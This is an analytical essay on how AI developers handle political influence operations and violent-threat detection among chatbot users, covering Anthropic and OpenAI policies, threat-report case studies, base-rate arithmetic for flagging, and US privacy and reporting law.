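The same revision spelled out what counts as deception. Anthropic had previously scattered its rules on fake accounts and fake news sites across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. It has now gathered them into one section, which covers deceptive activity "whether political or commercial", as Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* quotes the company. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to:

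- invent people or organisations to mislead others about where a message comes from, "how widely a view is held", or whether a human is speaking;
- conceal who is sponsoring a message meant to influence the public or officials;
- spread material through outlets that only appear to be independent of one another;
- plant misleading sources for search engines and AI systems to draw on;
- build or sell tools for any of this.

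Search Engine Journal connects the new rule on search engines and AI systems to GTG-54002, the network of fake newsrooms, whose articles were designed to raise the sites' search rankings.

On their wording, the two companies' rules treat some ordinary political work quite differently:

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic, since 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A party mass-produces adverts under its own name | Prohibited as scaled campaign messaging | Allowed if the adverts are not misleading |
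| A campaign tailors its messages to thousands of voters | Prohibited as scaled campaign messaging | Allowed without deception or misuse of personal data |
| A client pays for posts by 50 invented citizens | Prohibited as deceit | Prohibited as a false picture of public opinion |
| A company hides that it paid for an article about a proposed law | Prohibited as lobbying or deceit | Prohibited as hidden sponsorship |

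Anthropic's threat report defines influence operations more loosely than the policy does, as efforts to manipulate public discourse "with the intent to deceive, distort, or covertly influence" people, "typically" while concealing who is behind them. "Typically" means that an operation could qualify without concealing anything, and many people would say their political opponents distort the debate, so the policy gives users a clearer idea of what is allowed.

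The policy does not clearly protect people who need to hide their identity. A dissident who posts under an invented name and pretends to live in another town misleads readers about where the posts come from. The policy bans invented people only when the purpose is to mislead, so she could argue that her purpose is to avoid arrest. But the policy's new section contains no explicit exception for her, and a reviewer would have to guess at her motives.

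### Russian state-media editors

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes four cases that test these rules. In one, the company banned four accounts whose users were writing for Russian state media, including Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT.

Much of their work was ordinary editing. An employee of a state-owned outlet used Claude to write headlines, screen captions and voiceover scripts based on Russian newswires and statements from the Defence Ministry and the foreign intelligence service, and at least one of these texts was broadcast. Editors everywhere turn agency reports and government statements into captions, and RT's viewers can easily find out that the Russian state funds it.

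Other users deceived their audiences. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to write stories that a network of Russian and Moldovan outlets repeated, so that one claim seemed to have several independent confirmations. The same person spread invented allegations about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025. A contractor who wrote for Sputnik's Spanish service also supplied a Telegram channel presented as independent. In one state-media case, when Claude marked claims as unverified, the user told it to remove the warnings and present the claims as confirmed.

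Under the behaviour test, Anthropic has a stronger case against the former editor and the contractor than against the employee who wrote captions. If a state broadcaster openly puts its name on its output, the state's involvement alone does not make the output covert. Anthropic may have had another reason to ban the employee, since it does not offer Claude in Russia.

Twitter faced a similar problem in 2019, when it banned state-controlled media from buying adverts but let them keep their ordinary accounts. François expected the company to have trouble telling these outlets apart from taxpayer-funded public broadcasters that make their own editorial decisions.

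### An Iranian opposition movement in exile

The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, usually called the MEK, is an opposition movement in exile, and the National Council of Resistance of Iran is its political front. Anthropic linked a group of Claude users to the movement and found that at least four worked for the council's official media. It could not verify how closely the movement's leaders controlled their work.

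In the Iranian exile movement, a committee approved texts before publication and staff adapted them for different audiences. Writers replaced the protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with the movement's version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". Political parties do many of the same things. Exiles also have good reason to keep their contacts in Iran secret, because those contacts could be imprisoned if exposed.

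One user had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, told it in Persian that it was now the activist, and used it to hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that AI was involved. Anthropic calls this impersonation but does not report whether the activist had agreed to it. If he had, it would resemble a politician's staff answering letters in the politician's name, though people expect this from a politician's office and not from someone they know on Telegram.

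The group also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. It made videos promoting the political programme of the council's president, Maryam Rajavi, with AI-generated speakers who looked like average Iranians, and concealed that the speakers were not real people. Both acts were clearly deceptive, whatever one thinks of the programme or the Iranian government.

The group's Instagram accounts are harder to classify because their first posts deliberately left out the movement's name. An activist might do that for safety, and advertisers often wait to name their product. Here, the omission helped make an organised movement's posts look like neutral news.

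Some of the group's most dangerous work was profiling people inside Iran, which had little to do with persuasion. The group collected material from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history. Political parties in many democracies also keep detailed files on voters, but the group's files could do serious harm if the Iranian authorities obtained them.

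### A Bangladeshi with 29 accounts

The Awami League supporter in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts, switching between them to avoid usage limits and detection, not to pose as 29 citizens. He had written a program, "fake_news_3.py", that prompted Claude for 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches.

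Anthropic found no evidence that the Awami League had directed or paid him, so he may have been a sincere volunteer with no sponsor to hide. Volunteers for any party may write in simple language, attack its opponents and schedule videos in advance. Awami League supporters also had reason to stay anonymous, because Bangladesh's interim government banned the party's activities in May 2025.

He did wrong by inventing news stories that accused rival politicians and student leaders of being foreign agents or of wanting to govern like the Taliban. He aimed the videos at rural viewers who would take them for real reports, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

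This admission makes the case easy to decide. Without it, investigators would have had to check whether the stories were true, the kind of judgement about content that Facebook avoided in the Philippines. Developers who focus on behaviour may therefore still have to decide what is true, because one person with no sponsor or fake supporters can deceive thousands of people.

### A Kenyan who wrote posts fifty at a time

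Some of the Kenyan marketer's posts praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping an increase in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The marketer often gave Claude already-drafted posts and asked it to make them sound more human.

Honest campaigns also write posts in bulk. A charity might send its members sample posts and a hashtag, and ask them to post on the same afternoon. If the members agree with the message and use their own accounts, readers get a fair idea of how many people support it, even though the charity wrote the words. In the Kenya case, by contrast, the user told Claude to make the posts look like spontaneous comments and not a campaign, and Anthropic found fake accounts promoting the minister on X.

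Anthropic also says that Kenyan agencies commonly pay local influencers to promote political messages. These influencers are real people and may believe what they post. Concealing the payment would break the new policy's rule on sponsorship, but a developer that sees only the drafts can't tell whether the influencers disclosed it. Anthropic did not identify who commissioned the Kenyan posts and found no evidence of government involvement, so its evidence of deception consists of the instructions and the fake accounts.

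Ghostwriting is another common practice that can conceal a sponsor. Politicians use speechwriters without deceiving anyone, because the audience knows whose interests the speaker represents. Anthropic linked one Claude user with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The user wrote testimony about the war in Sudan for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, and made sure that neither speech mentioned the Emirates. The two speakers were supposed to seem like independent local witnesses, and diplomats would have judged their evidence differently if they had known who wrote it.

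### OpenAI's report on posts against data centres

On 10 June 2026, OpenAI exposed an operation, probably Chinese, that had posted against American data centres, and named it Data Center Bandwagon. OpenAI had a stake in the debate because it needs data centres to train and run its models, and local opposition can delay their construction.

The operators wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese and asked for English comments in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. They also requested comic strips about capacity auctions, in which a power grid operator pays in advance for future electricity supply. The strips drew on a real regional newspaper and blamed data centres for rising household bills. Accounts on X that were probably fake posted this material alongside links to genuine news stories.

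The best evidence of deception comes from work reports that the operators asked ChatGPT to write or edit. These describe how to create believable everyday personas on Facebook, keep backup accounts and hide the connections between accounts from the platform. Residents who object to a data centre do not need these methods. OpenAI concluded that the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

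The operators' other requests make that conclusion more plausible, because someone who only cared about electricity bills would not have made them. They asked for insults against Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li, which ChatGPT refused to write. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and urged a former Chinese police officer there to talk about America's "dark side".

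The data-centre campaign fits the behaviour test well. Electricity prices are a legitimate subject, and the operators seem to have taken at least some of their facts from the local press, but they invented the Americans who were supposedly complaining.

But real Americans are complaining too, and OpenAI benefits if the public starts to associate them with China. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that OpenAI's claim echoed recent rhetoric from others in the technology industry. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* pointed out in its headline that the campaign had "achieved basically nothing". A company can gain from choosing to publicise a tiny campaign against its interests, even if its report is accurate.

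Retellings by others can add to that benefit. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief from a Washington think-tank, described the operators as working "on behalf of Beijing", without OpenAI's qualifications. Bloomberg's headline said that the accounts "fuel" the opposition, although OpenAI had found little or no engagement with most of the posts. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) was more careful, reporting that the campaigns did not appear to have been effective.

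OpenAI answered part of this objection in the report. It called the debate legitimate and acknowledged that the operators had exploited existing concerns. It wrote that the operation was significant because it showed which messages Chinese operators were testing, not because it had changed public opinion. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, made the same distinction. He accused the Chinese Communist Party of trying to divide Americans but accepted that there were "legitimate questions about data centers" (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

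But OpenAI also described AI infrastructure as a foundation of American technological leadership and economic growth. That is an argument for building data centres and adds nothing to the evidence about who ran the accounts.

OpenAI had an even more direct interest in another case in the report. From late 2025, a group of X accounts claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised. OpenAI called these claims entirely false and connected the accounts to the Chinese campaign against American tariffs. None of the posts appeared to contain text from OpenAI's models, so the company used public activity to make the connection. The accounts had repeatedly promoted posts from the tariff campaign, and accounts from both groups had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other.

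The accounts that quoted this post were all new, with few or no followers, and X appears to have suspended them independently of OpenAI, so they were probably fake. But a real customer who believed that OpenAI had leaked their data might post much the same complaint, and outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own assurance that no leak occurred.

### How often investigators mislabel real people

The best-known dispute over mislabelled speech concerns Hamilton 68, a website launched in 2017 by the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund. The site tracked about 600 Twitter accounts that the alliance linked to Russian influence, and journalists used it to report that Russian bots were promoting particular topics. The alliance kept the list of accounts secret.

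Twitter's staff identified the accounts on the list and concluded that many belonged to ordinary people, including American conservatives with no apparent connection to Russia. The public learned of this in January 2023, when the journalist Matt Taibbi published internal Twitter emails. The alliance replied that it had never claimed Russia controlled every account, and that the media had often misdescribed the project. That is a fair criticism of some of the coverage. But people who merely repeated themes that Russia also promoted could end up on what the public took to be a list of Russian agents, and they could not object because they did not know they were on it.

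Investigators can also harm real activists even when they correctly identify a fake account. In July 2018 Facebook removed an event page for a protest against a white-nationalist rally in Washington because Resisters, the page that had created the event, appeared to be fake. Genuine activist groups had joined as co-hosts and were organising the protest themselves. They complained that Facebook had treated their work as foreign propaganda.

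In 2020, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer, a widely used program for identifying automated Twitter accounts, by tracking its scores over three months for 4,134 accounts already known to be bots or humans. The scores varied over time and were less reliable for German accounts than for English ones, so researchers who trusted the program would have counted many people as bots and many bots as people.

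Coordination seems to be a better sign of a covert influence operation than automation. In 2022 Schoch and colleagues found that in the influence campaigns in Twitter's public archive, an average of 74 per cent of a campaign's accounts had posted or reposted the same messages as other members at nearly the same time. Such coordination was very rare among the ordinary users they chose for comparison. But Twitter had decided which accounts belonged in the archive, perhaps partly because of such patterns, so the study cannot show how often Twitter was wrong. Groups of real activists who post together would also be harder to distinguish from a fake campaign than users chosen at random.

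Anthropic tested its models on 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections, including requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 per cent of the time. These results suggest that the models can tell harmful requests from legitimate ones when the difference is fairly clear. They do not measure how often Anthropic bans honest campaigners, which depends on how investigators judge a whole account and sometimes on activity the investigators can't see.

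In 2019, François recommended better evidence and argued that removing political accounts, especially during elections, deserves much closer scrutiny than removing spam, although companies use similar methods for both. She asked how platforms would notify users who had acted in good faith and been caught by mistake, whether those users could appeal, and whether companies would publish figures regularly. The same questions apply to AI developers, whose users may lose their accounts before they have published anything.

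### What would settle where the line lies

One way to test whether developers ignore opinions is to give reviewers pairs of cases that differ only in politics. One reviewer might see the Kenyan file as it is, while another sees it with the government and the opposition swapped. If they decided differently, the reviewers' political views or the company's interests would be affecting their decisions. OpenAI could run the same test on its data-centre case by having the invented Americans praise data centres. It would also help to know whether OpenAI has found covert campaigns in favour of the AI industry, and whether it publicises them as readily as campaigns against it.

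Developers could also publish how many political accounts they restore on appeal and why they originally banned each one. For every operation they expose, they could state separately whether they found a hidden sponsor, invented people or false claims. Readers would then see that the Bangladeshi case depended on false claims, and that Anthropic did not identify a sponsor in the Kenyan one.

These figures would show whether developers apply their rules consistently, but not whether the rules draw the line correctly. Deciding where to draw it requires choosing between the audience's interest in knowing who is speaking and the speaker's interest in staying safe. The Emirati and Iranian cases suggest asking whether the audience would judge the message differently if it knew what was hidden, and whether revealing it would put someone in danger. Developers could publish their answers for difficult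 examples, such as a paid influencer who agrees with the client or a dissident with an invented biography. Publishing them before a real case arose would make it harder for a government to pressure developers into treating its critics as a covert operation.

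## Whether conversations reveal who will turn violent

Some attackers have told a chatbot about their violent thoughts, but many people who write such things never hurt anyone. Only a tiny share of a chatbot's users are planning an attack, so even a very accurate search for them will mostly find harmless people.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot has one billion users and that ten of them are planning an attack. A classifier flags nine of the ten, but it also wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of everyone else, or about 100,000 people. Staff then review the flags. They dismiss 99.9 per cent of the false ones, which leaves about 100, and keep eight of the nine true ones.

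| Stage | Users planning an attack | Other users | Chance that one of these people is planning an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 | About 1 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| After the classifier | 9 | About 100,000 | About 1 in 11,000 |
| After human review | 8 | About 100 | About 1 in 13 |

Reviewers would turn a list that is useless to the police into one of 108 names, eight of them attackers. To do so, they would have to read the private conversations of about 100,000 innocent people, and two attackers would still go undetected.

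Rough figures for the number of users are public, but no developer has published how many of its users plan attacks, what share of those users its classifiers catch, how many harmless users it flags, or how often its reviewers mistake harmless users for dangerous ones or the reverse.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which compares detecting mental health emergencies to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test for such a disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The attackers in the example are 10,000 times rarer than people with that disease. The post estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent and 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but it gives no estimate for violence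 towards others.

The result also depends on the kind of violence the company is looking for. Darren Zhou threatened one woman, and threats like his are surely more common than plans for a mass shooting. If 1,000 of the billion users were planning to seriously hurt someone and the error rates stayed the same, the police would receive 800 correct referrals and about 100 mistaken ones. The same system could therefore be poor at finding mass shooters and fairly good at finding people who threaten a former partner.

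### What attackers disclose beforehand

Threat assessment grew out of the US Secret Service's work after attacks on public figures. Assessors look at what a person says and does for signs of a planned attack on a particular target. One such sign is leakage, or telling someone else about an intention to do harm. *Domestic Terrorists' Contact with System Stakeholders Before Attacks* (McBride and Jenkins, 2024) counts hints and innuendo as leakage, as well as direct statements, and notes that people may leak without meaning to.

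In *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021) examined public records on 170 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. They found that 79 of the attackers (46.5 per cent) had communicated their intent to do harm beforehand. The share was much higher among attackers aged 20 or under (18 of 21) and among those who attacked primary or secondary schools (12 of 13).

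Other researchers have found more leakage. *Are the Deadliest Mass Shootings Preventable?* (Lankford, Adkins and Madfis, 2019) found that 87 per cent of attackers in the 15 deadliest American cases over two decades had revealed violent thoughts or intent. Stateline's *Most mass shooters show warning signs before attacks, study finds* reports a figure of nearly 86 per cent from a study of 171 shootings between 1999 and 2024. Both studies counted violent thoughts as well as stated intentions, which probably explains part of the difference from Peterson and colleagues' figure. Peterson and colleagues also acknowledge that some attackers may have leaked plans without any public record of it, so their figure may be too low.

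A chatbot developer would have seen few of these warnings. Of the 79 attackers who leaked their intent, 52 did so in person and only ten online. But most of these attacks happened before chatbots were widely used, and some attackers now use them for planning. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites a man who asked ChatGPT about explosives before a vehicle explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025. It also cites a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months refining a manifesto and an attack plan with a chatbot before stabbing three girls at school.

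Planning of this kind may not be leakage in the usual sense. Peterson and colleagues found that leakage was more common among attackers who had received counselling or had been suicidal, and suggested that it is often a cry for help. Someone who asks a chatbot about explosives, by contrast, may only want help with the plan. A developer might therefore see preparations that the attacker hides from friends, but too few cases are known to tell how often this happens.

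All these percentages describe people who did attack, but a reviewer needs to know how likely someone who has made a threat is to carry it out. These figures can be very different. Of the 170 shooters, 121 had been suicidal beforehand or intended to die in the attack. Yet if OpenAI's estimate held for a service with a billion weekly users, about 1.5 million of them would show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and almost none of them would shoot anyone.

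The New York University proposal that the Social Science Research Council summarises would require a threat to be specific before a company reports it. But in the research on leakage, 44 of the 79 attackers who leaked had spoken only of violence in general. A strict demand for details would have excluded those 44, though some may have given other signs of a plan. OpenAI's looser criteria should miss fewer such people but will also catch more people who are harmless.

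### How well professionals predict violence

Clinicians often assess the risk of violence with structured tools. Some tools produce a score, while with others the clinician reviews known risk factors and makes the final judgement. In 2012 Seena Fazel and colleagues combined the results of 73 samples covering nearly 25,000 people, many of them prisoners or psychiatric patients. Of the people rated as moderate or high risk by tools for predicting violence, 41 per cent went on to commit a violent offence, compared with 9 per cent of those rated as low risk.

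Those results come from groups in which violence was fairly common. The tools identified 92 per cent of the people who later became violent, but also wrongly flagged 64 per cent of those who did not. If reviewers in the worked example wrongly flagged people at that 64 per cent rate, about 64,000 innocent users would still be flagged after review, rather than 100.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to reviewers, because many false flags on a chatbot concern novelists or students, who are easier to rule out than prisoners with a violent past. But no one has shown that reviewers can dismiss 99.9 per cent of false flags while keeping nearly all the true ones.

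Schools offer better evidence about people who make threats. In a field test published in 2004, Dewey Cornell and colleagues trained teams in 35 American schools to assess threats by pupils. The teams assessed 188 threats and resolved about 70 per cent as transient, meaning the pupil had been joking or angry and had no lasting intention to hurt anyone. As far as the researchers could determine, pupils carried out none of the violent threats. Some might have done so if the teams had not intervened, and 188 cases are too few to measure the risk of something as rare as a shooting. The teams could settle most cases by talking to a pupil whom staff already knew, which a reviewer at OpenAI cannot do.

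### How far researchers have tested prediction from chatbot conversations

Researchers have tested whether software can recognise violent statements in chatbot conversations, but recognising them is much easier than predicting who will act on them. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected conversations from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages, so the researchers used a Google model to label them.

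The model marked 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts about others. Two researchers read them all and agreed with the model on 82 (61.7 per cent). It did better with suicidal thoughts, where they confirmed 69 of 81. The researchers had revised their instructions several times to help the model distinguish role-play from sincere statements, but it still made mistakes.

Dividing the 51 false flags by the total of almost 400,000 messages understates the error rate, because that total includes the chatbot's replies, to which the label did not apply. Some participants exchanged tens of thousands of messages, so a heavy user could be wrongly flagged even if the error rate per message is low. The researchers checked only a small sample of the messages that the model had not flagged, so the study can't show how many violent statements the model missed.

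All the participants showed signs of delusional thinking, so they were not typical users. Violent statements are probably rarer in ordinary conversations, so if the model made mistakes at the same rate, a larger share of its flags there would be false.

People disagree about such messages too. On 560 messages covering all 28 of the study's labels, agreement between the human raters was 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. These raters had written the definitions themselves and only had to decide what a message expressed, while a company's reviewer also has to judge what the user will do.

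One participant believed that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to be killed, then died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. A reviewer who treated the messages only as a threat to OpenAI's staff would have recognised an emergency but might not have realised that the participant was in the most danger.

Some developers' research examines what chatbots write instead of predicting what users will do. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) built detectors that check only the chatbot's replies for eight kinds of behaviour that may put users at psychological risk. They used 47,062 replies from a synthetic dataset. The researchers argue that a company can't monitor psychological harm directly because it depends so much on each user's circumstances. The same is true of violence, which may depend on a gun, an argument or a lost job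 that the user never mentions.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in cases of possible harm to others improved by 52 per cent when the warning signs were spread over several conversations, and by 16 per cent when they appeared within a single long conversation. The tests used conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations and measured whether the model replied as intended. They didn't measure how many dangerous users the company would find or how many harmless ones it would report.

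### What the police can add to a conversation

Supporters of wider reporting point out that a company can refer a user without predicting that the user will turn violent, because the police can check what the company can't. The study that Stateline describes found that warning signs were often scattered among friends, relatives, colleagues and institutions, none of whom knew about all of them.

*Fame Seeking Fixation and Leakage* (2026), by the American research organisation CNA, gives the example of a man who belonged to an online chat that glorified school shootings. He told a former fellow patient from hospital about a document connected to his plans, and that person reported him to the police, who prevented the attack. The man had been in hospital because of homicidal thoughts and a preoccupation with school shootings, so his fellow patient had more reason to take the document seriously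 than a stranger reading it online.

Police had also visited the Tumbler Ridge attacker's home several times before the attack because of mental health concerns, and had once temporarily removed firearms, according to the Financial Express. Neither the police nor OpenAI had both this history and her chatbot conversations, and it is not clear that combining them would have changed what officers did. The Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI* reported in July 2026 that British Columbia's attorney general, when asked about the family's earlier contact with police, pointed to the police investigation and a forthcoming coroner's inquest.

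Many attackers have some police record. CNA's *Trends and Recommendations Mass Public Shootings* (2026) found that 58 per cent of mass public shooters had been in contact with the criminal justice system before their attack. How much a record check helps depends on how many innocent users also have a record. In the worked example, the police receive the names of eight attackers and about 100 other people. If 58 per cent of the attackers and 30 per cent of the others had a record, a check would identify about five attackers and 30 innocent people. A search for something rarer, such as a recent seizure of guns, would wrongly single out fewer people but probably also find fewer attackers.

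A clean record should not end an inquiry, since 42 per cent of the shooters had no such contact. Records can also mislead, because someone whose family once called the police during a mental health crisis will look more suspicious than someone who wrote the same words without that call on record.

### How useful tips from companies are

No police force appears to have published how many tips about violence from AI developers proved useful. The cases reported in the press range from Zhou's guilty plea to the South Korean threat that turned out to be a joke. Neither these cases nor the two news stories that OpenAI cites are a fair sample.

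German police received more than 200,000 reports of child sexual abuse in 2024 and judged that about half did not involve a crime under German law. Most such reports come from technology companies through the American clearing house. Tips about possible violence are harder to assess, so there is little reason to expect them to be more accurate.

A good tip can also fail because the police mishandle it. In January 2018 a caller warned the FBI about the young man who would kill 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, the following month. The FBI later admitted it had not passed the information to its Miami office. Such failures could become more likely if agencies receive more weak tips without hiring more people to examine them.

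### What data would settle the right threshold

Developers would have to publish the number of users at each stage, from automated flag to human review to referral, and count mass attacks, threats to a named person and threats to the company separately. Police would have to report back on whether they found a weapon, a real target, a relevant record or nothing of concern. The safety report OpenAI has promised for early 2027 may not include this information. According to Rijo, the company has promised "relevant data" and anonymised examples but has not listed the metrics it will publish.

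Even complete figures on referred users would be hard to interpret, because if the police visit someone who then does nothing, they may have prevented an attack or frightened a harmless person. Researchers could compare users just above the threshold for referral with similar users just below it. OpenAI has a comparison group in the users it reviewed but did not report under its old criteria and would report under its current, looser ones. Someone would have to match those users' accounts to police or court records to learn what happened to them, which would intrude on the privacy of people the company decided not to report.

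To measure how many cases companies miss, investigators have to start from attacks. After each one, they could check whether the attacker had used a chatbot, whether the company had flagged the account, and why it did or didn't act. Companies could also test their reviewers on conversations from known attackers, mixed with fiction and angry outbursts from people who never hurt anyone. If the reviewers didn't know which were which, hindsight wouldn't affect their judgements, as it does every judgement about the Tumbler Ridge account.

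Mass attacks are so rare that one company might need many years to collect enough cases to measure how well its detection works. With only ten attackers, catching one more or one fewer changes the detection rate by ten percentage points. Companies would have to pool their results. They could learn sooner from more common crimes such as stalking and assault, although a method that works for those may not work for mass shootings.

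The public would still have to decide how many innocent people the police may investigate for each attacker they find. In the worked example the number is about 12. Many people might accept that number if an officer only checks a database, but not if armed police search 12 homes.

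## What the law permits, requires and forbids

American, European and Canadian law all allow a developer to warn the police that a user may be about to kill someone, but they differ on whether the developer has to. In the United States, much depends on a statute that Congress passed in 1986, before email was common.

### The emergency exception

The Stored Communications Act forbids companies that carry or store the public's communications from revealing the contents to anyone, with some exceptions. The most important exception for threats of violence, section 2702(b)(8) of title 18 of the US Code, allows a company to give communications to a "governmental entity" if the company believes in good faith that someone could die or be seriously hurt and that the authorities need the information at once. A parallel clause allows the same for names, IP addresses and other records.

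Congress added the emergency exception to the Stored Communications Act in 2001 and relaxed it a year later. A company originally needed a reasonable belief in an immediate danger, but now it needs only an honest belief in a danger that can't wait. A referral therefore doesn't break the Act just because the threat turns out to be a joke. The exception doesn't require a company to report anyone.

Other exceptions apply to other kinds of disclosure:

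| Who may receive a conversation | Condition | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A US government body | An emergency involving danger of death or serious injury | Does not cover threats to property |
| The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children | A report of child sexual abuse material | Covers only what relates to the report |
| A law enforcement agency | The company came across the contents inadvertently, and they seem to concern a crime | May not fit contents that a classifier was built to find |
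| Anyone | Disclosure is necessary to run the service or protect the company's rights or property | Concerns the company's own interests, not the public's |
| Anyone | The user consents | A court may not treat acceptance of a long privacy policy as consent |

If the Act applies to Anthropic, the emergency exception does not cover every disclosure the company's privacy policy allows, because the policy also covers serious harm to property. Anthropic would have to rely on another exception for those disclosures, for example by arguing that users consented when they accepted the policy. Developers would also need another exception to share intelligence on propaganda campaigns, where nobody's life is in danger, or to publish threat reports that quote users' prompts. They can argue that they are protecting their own services, which is more convincing when a hacker uses Claude to attack other companies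 than when a propagandist only uses it to write posts.

The Act defines a "governmental entity" as a federal, state or local body in the United States, so foreign police do not qualify. This may be one reason warnings about users in South Korea and Brazil went through the FBI. O'Leary's letter promises direct points of contact with Canadian police. OpenAI could give them a user's name and IP address, but because of the definition it might need another exception to send the conversation.

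The US Code (GPO, 2010) also requires the Attorney General to report to Congress each year on emergency disclosures to the Justice Department. The report must give the number of accounts involved and summarise the cases that investigators closed without charges. These summaries could supply some of the missing evidence about false alarms, although they leave out disclosures to local police.

### Whether the Act applies to chatbots

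The Act covers electronic communication services, which let users send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. The legal publisher Mondaq explains that a service may be one, both or neither, and that courts have reached different results.

*Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that this law covers chatbot companies and protects both prompts and replies as the contents of communications. Pfefferkorn says a communication does not need a person at each end, because courts have readily treated exchanges between a browser and a web server as electronic communications for over 20 years.

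Federal investigators seem to agree with Pfefferkorn. An agent of Homeland Security Investigations cited the Act when applying for a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, though she admits that he may have copied the wording from his usual template. The FBI also obtained a warrant for a suspect's prompts to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, but it is sealed, so its legal basis is unknown. Lawyers on a panel described by the law firm Perkins Coie thought that many chatbots probably fall into both categories.

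Two rulings suggest that the Act may not cover AI developers. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that the airline JetBlue did not become a communication service just because customers sent it information through its website. An AI developer could likewise argue that it sells answers rather than a communication service. In 2024 a California appeals court held that the Act did not protect messages that Snap and Meta could also use for their own business purposes. The Act covers a remote computing service only if the company is authorized to use the contents solely for storage and processing, and AI developers that train models on conversations use them for more than that.

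The California ruling is contested. The state's supreme court agreed to review it, and federal courts do not have to follow it. Lawfare argues that Congress defined the covered companies broadly so that the law would still apply as technology changed.

If chatbots fall outside the Act, federal law would give their users much less protection. A developer could voluntarily hand over a conversation without an emergency, and the police might try to get one with a subpoena, which does not require a judge to find probable cause. The main remaining limits would be the Constitution, state law and the company's own promises. But coverage could expose users abroad to more surveillance. Pervaiz (2026) points out that the same definitions shape Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American intelligence agencies compel companies to help them collect foreigners' communications.

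### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

Section 2258A of the same title requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center as soon as reasonably possible. In 2024 Congress extended this duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of children. It also raised the maximum fine to $850,000 for a large provider's first deliberate failure to report, and required providers to keep the reported material for a year.

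A company must report the material once it has actual knowledge of it, including when it finds the material through its own searches. The section expressly does not require companies to monitor users or search for the material.

The section uses the Stored Communications Act's definition of a provider, so a developer that claimed to be outside the Act would also be claiming that it had no legal duty to send these reports. OpenAI sent more than 100,000 of them in the first half of 2026. Federal law imposes no comparable duty to report threats of violence.

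### When a company's search becomes the state's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, but not by private companies. If a company reads a customer's messages for its own reasons and passes them to the police, the police may look at what the company examined. They generally need a warrant to look further.

In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software recognised one of four images attached to an email as known abuse material. AOL forwarded the email to the National Center, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four. The federal appeals court in Denver ruled that the center was a government body, or at least acted as the government's agent. It also found that the analyst had gone beyond AOL's search and carried out a new one without a warrant by opening the email and the other three images.

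In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four images in a man's email to files that Google staff had seen before. Nobody at Google opened his copies, but a police officer in San Diego did, without a warrant. The appeals court in San Francisco held that the officer had learned more than Google knew, and overturned the conviction. Appeals courts in New Orleans and Cincinnati had accepted similar police searches because a digital match is almost certain to be right.

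A text conversation has no such match. A classifier's score is a guess about meaning, so officers who open a conversation that no employee has read would learn much more from it than the company knew. OpenAI's practice of having staff read a conversation before a referral therefore also makes the evidence easier to use in court. That may not be true of everything the company sends. In Darren Zhou's case, the FBI passed on two months of chat history. If reviewers had read only the alarming parts, and the police had no warrant for the rest, a defendant could argue that the police had searched those other conversations themselves. Officers can act without a warrant in a real emergency, but it is harder to claim an emergency once the suspect is in custody.

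To count as private, a search must also have been done for the company's own reasons. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), Yahoo had investigated a network of accounts selling child abuse, reported it and met federal agents. The federal appeals court in San Francisco still treated the search as private, because Yahoo wanted to rid its service of such customers and no law required it to search. Yahoo's investigation closely resembled the account-level monitoring that AI developers do.

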